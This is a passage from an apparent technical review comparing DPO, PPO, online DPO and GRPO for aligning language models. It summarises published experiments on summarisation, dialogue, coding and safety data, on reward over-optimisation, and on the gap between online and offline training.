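Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence, the two quantities in the KL-penalised objective. They made 22 training runs, which included DPO with four values of β between 0.05 and 5 and PPO with four KL targets between 3 and 12, and evaluated each policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with two versions of PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward.

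That last result is better evidence about PPO than about DPO, because PPO with the true reward maximises exactly what the plot shows. A fully optimised run could not fall below DPO, so these runs must have stopped well short of their optimum. Shi and colleagues, in their work on the performance gap, attribute DPO's win to a weak reward model, trained from GPT-2 Large for only three epochs. This could explain why DPO beat ordinary PPO, but not why it beat PPO with the true scores.

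The second task was summarising Reddit posts. DPO and PPO started from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the base model's, while DPO's changed much less. SFT on the chosen responses barely improved on the starting model. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

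People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 votes. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the lead is probably real but modest. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% with a simpler prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it matched human judgements better.

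The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. A publicly available PPO model failed to beat a 2.8-billion-parameter base model without fine-tuning at any prompt or temperature tried. The stand-in for PPO was a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses, from which 128 responses were sampled and the one that a reward model scored highest was kept. DPO did as well or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

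### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much a PPO baseline depends on its settings. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a reward for programs that pass all the tests. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within five attempts. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

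| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

With the first settings, PPO cut the SFT model's success rate on introductory problems by more than half, to below DPO's. Normalising the advantages, which puts the scores in a batch on a common scale, recovered most of the loss. The last change, slowly updating the reference model towards the policy, improves results further. It also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

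Tuning PPO made less difference in dialogue. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, an independent reward model scored the untuned PPO policy at 0.706 and the tuned one at 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons with DPO and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

The largest differences came when the preference data did not resemble the model's own responses. Xu and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on general instructions, and trained it on safety preferences. PPO's responses were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's only 55.4%. Several changes to the data helped DPO:

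| DPO training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| After SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness score of 1.69. The gain from removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe fits the finding that pairs of similar responses can cause harmful likelihood displacement. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe made the model safer still, but it also discarded information about which safe answer was more helpful.

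On CodeContest, a harder programming test, Code Llama solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which had trained it to write meaningless code. The choice of preference pairs probably contributed to DPO's poor results. For ordinary DPO, both the correct and incorrect programs came from the dataset rather than the model. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response whenever all five of the model's own attempts failed, so on difficult problems the chosen program could be one that the model would almost never write.

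Other methods beat PPO in some experiments. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, the SFT model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems in APPS, PPO solved 29.4%, and iterative DPO solved 20.9%. In the safety experiments on the first Llama model, 100% of iterative DPO's responses were safe, compared with 98.6% of PPO's.

### The same labels for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and with PPO on the same labelled pairs from each of five datasets. PPO's reward model was trained only on those pairs, and the prompts for PPO came from the same dataset. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The model scored 56.8 before preference training.

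| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset where they compared the two, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data had a much larger effect, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. They did not equalise computation, and PPO needed more because it also involved training a reward model and generating new responses.

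PPO's advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while DPO was ahead by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. Almost all of PPO's gain in safety came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3, and most of its loss in truthfulness came from Nectar. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

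A better reward model improved PPO's results only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. Selecting the best of 16 responses with the larger reward model improved on the SFT model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But after PPO training, the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results in school mathematics.

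The pattern was similar with Llama 3 8B as the base model. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.8. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO run with the larger reward model reduced its score to 58.9, a drop several times the size of its lead over DPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

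A benchmark score does not show how far a policy has moved from its reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the quality of a policy changes as it is optimised harder, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the preference data, a second reward model learns from those labels, and the policy optimises the second model's scores. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward follows

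R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

where a and b are fitted constants. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines. By the time d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence about 7.4 times, the formula predicts that the whole gain has gone.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO also follows this pattern, even though it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. The win rate against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a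 quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well.

Runs with a weak KL constraint performed best after only a quarter of the dataset, then got worse. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training can't be the cause. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and performed worst. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Language models therefore do show the better control that Azar and colleagues predicted for IPO, although IPO has brought no clear advantage on benchmarks.

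The DPO loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor how accurately the implicit rewards ranked pairs predicted the win rate. As the probability of the chosen responses fell, the win rate first improved and then declined. Some fall in this probability is to be expected after SFT on the chosen responses.

A preference for long answers explained only part of the over-optimisation. Implicit rewards tracked length, especially in the smallest model, but a version of DPO that corrects for length still had a hump-shaped curve.

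### Online and offline training at equal KL

The experiments on direct methods show that DPO over-optimises, but they include no reinforcement-learning runs for comparison. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plots online and offline training on one chart. Both used IPO's loss and differed only in the source of the responses, which was a fixed dataset for offline training and the current policy for online training. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used them to fit a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then judged the policy's new responses.

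Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was widest in summarisation and helpfulness. Better tuning does not explain the result, because Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, regularisation and training length for the offline runs but used one fixed configuration for the online runs. More computation might explain it, since they did not try to equalise computation between the two methods.

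To test whether the online runs just saw a better range of responses, they saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This closed little of the gap, except on Chatbot Arena data. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling makes a difference because it gives the policy, early in training, responses that only a much later version would write. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data can be slightly out of date.

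High-quality responses were not enough by themselves either. When both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model and performed far worse than the policy that generated the data. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which was the starting point for training.

The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues expect similar results for DPO, which they did not test.

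### Why a reward model might help

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and sampling new responses adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigated this with Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO's loss for both offline and online training, so differences between DPO and PPO as optimisers could not explain any gap in the results. In each online round, the policy wrote 25 responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair.

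One online round starting from the SFT model beat offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. An online round after offline DPO improved the policy further without new human labels. Adding prompts to make the online training set almost three times as large made hardly any difference.

The source of the original pairs explains part of the gap between online and offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues built a new dataset from the SFT model's own responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, so that the offline pairs were also on-policy at the start of training. An online round starting from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO. But an online round starting from the DPO policy still helped, so the match between the data and the starting model cannot explain the whole gap.

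Separate reward models also predicted held-out labels more accurately than a reward built from a policy's log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model to that reward made it even less accurate. The three ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many responses, and the order became clearer as the number of responses grew.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

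The explanation is plausible for summarisation, but incomplete optimisation may also contribute to the gap. The theorem that makes the gap surprising assumes that both methods reach their optimum. With one label per pair, the DPO loss usually has no finite minimum, so the results depend on when training stops.

Shi and colleagues tested their explanation, which depends on whether the policy or the reward model is more limited. They trained GPT-2 Large on safety prompts, with another model supplying the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. Online DPO won when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, and also when they restricted both. These results match their theory, as does a further test in which separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward when preference data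 were scarce.

They interpret the results of both Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues as cases where RLHF had a good reward signal. But neither study measured whether its policies could express the optimum, so these larger comparisons do not test the theory directly.

### Online DPO and GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, which is widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO needs no value function because it scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. In mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a DPO pair.

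They also varied how often DPO refreshed the copy of the policy that generates responses. Online DPO refreshes it after every update, while offline DPO never does, so all the offline responses come from the starting model. The mathematics columns show accuracy. AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, test instruction following.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
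|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO were about equally good in mathematics. On instructions, online DPO led by 8 points on one test and GRPO by 4 on the other. Offline DPO was well behind both, although its responses came from the model that training started from and were labelled by the same reward source. It lacked responses generated later in training. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, but for general instructions, training with such rare refreshes was unstable.

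The mathematics results contrast with Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which iterative DPO failed on code although the feedback was also nearly perfect. One likely reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any prompt for which the model produced no correct answer, so both responses in every pair came from the model. Xu and colleagues used solutions from the dataset for such prompts.

With online DPO on mathematics, responses tended to become very short, and the reward fell, unless the reference model was updated along with the generator. But updating the reference means that the policy is no longer held close to the starting model. Some runs also diverged suddenly, although a larger ε in the Adam optimiser made this less common. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a small ε keeps Adam's steps large even when the gradient is close to zero, as it is when the DPO loss is saturated.

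Adding an SFT term, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, did not help, because the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much in these runs. Loss of variety remained a problem, and in mathematics the entropy of the model's next-token predictions dropped sharply under both GRPO and online DPO.

The reward had a larger effect than the choice between the two algorithms. Online DPO on general instructions alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task together raised it to 57.3% and kept the gains in instruction following. All these experiments started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the two methods also perform alike in much larger models.

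### How developers use DPO

DPO spread quickly among developers of open models because it needed little compute and was easy to run. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with it. In their experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's average score by 4.2 points, with gains of 12.7 in truthfulness and 8.6 in instruction following, but did not improve its score for factual knowledge.

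Large companies kept using reinforcement learning for their best-known systems. Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while DPO led many academic benchmarks. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the case for on-policy training. Some recent open models, such as Olmo 3, are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

DPO also needs less memory than GRPO, even when it trains on fresh responses, because each update holds only two responses per prompt instead of the whole group. If the generator is refreshed only occasionally, it can also generate many responses in parallel while training continues. This saves the most time with large models, where generation takes a lot of compute.
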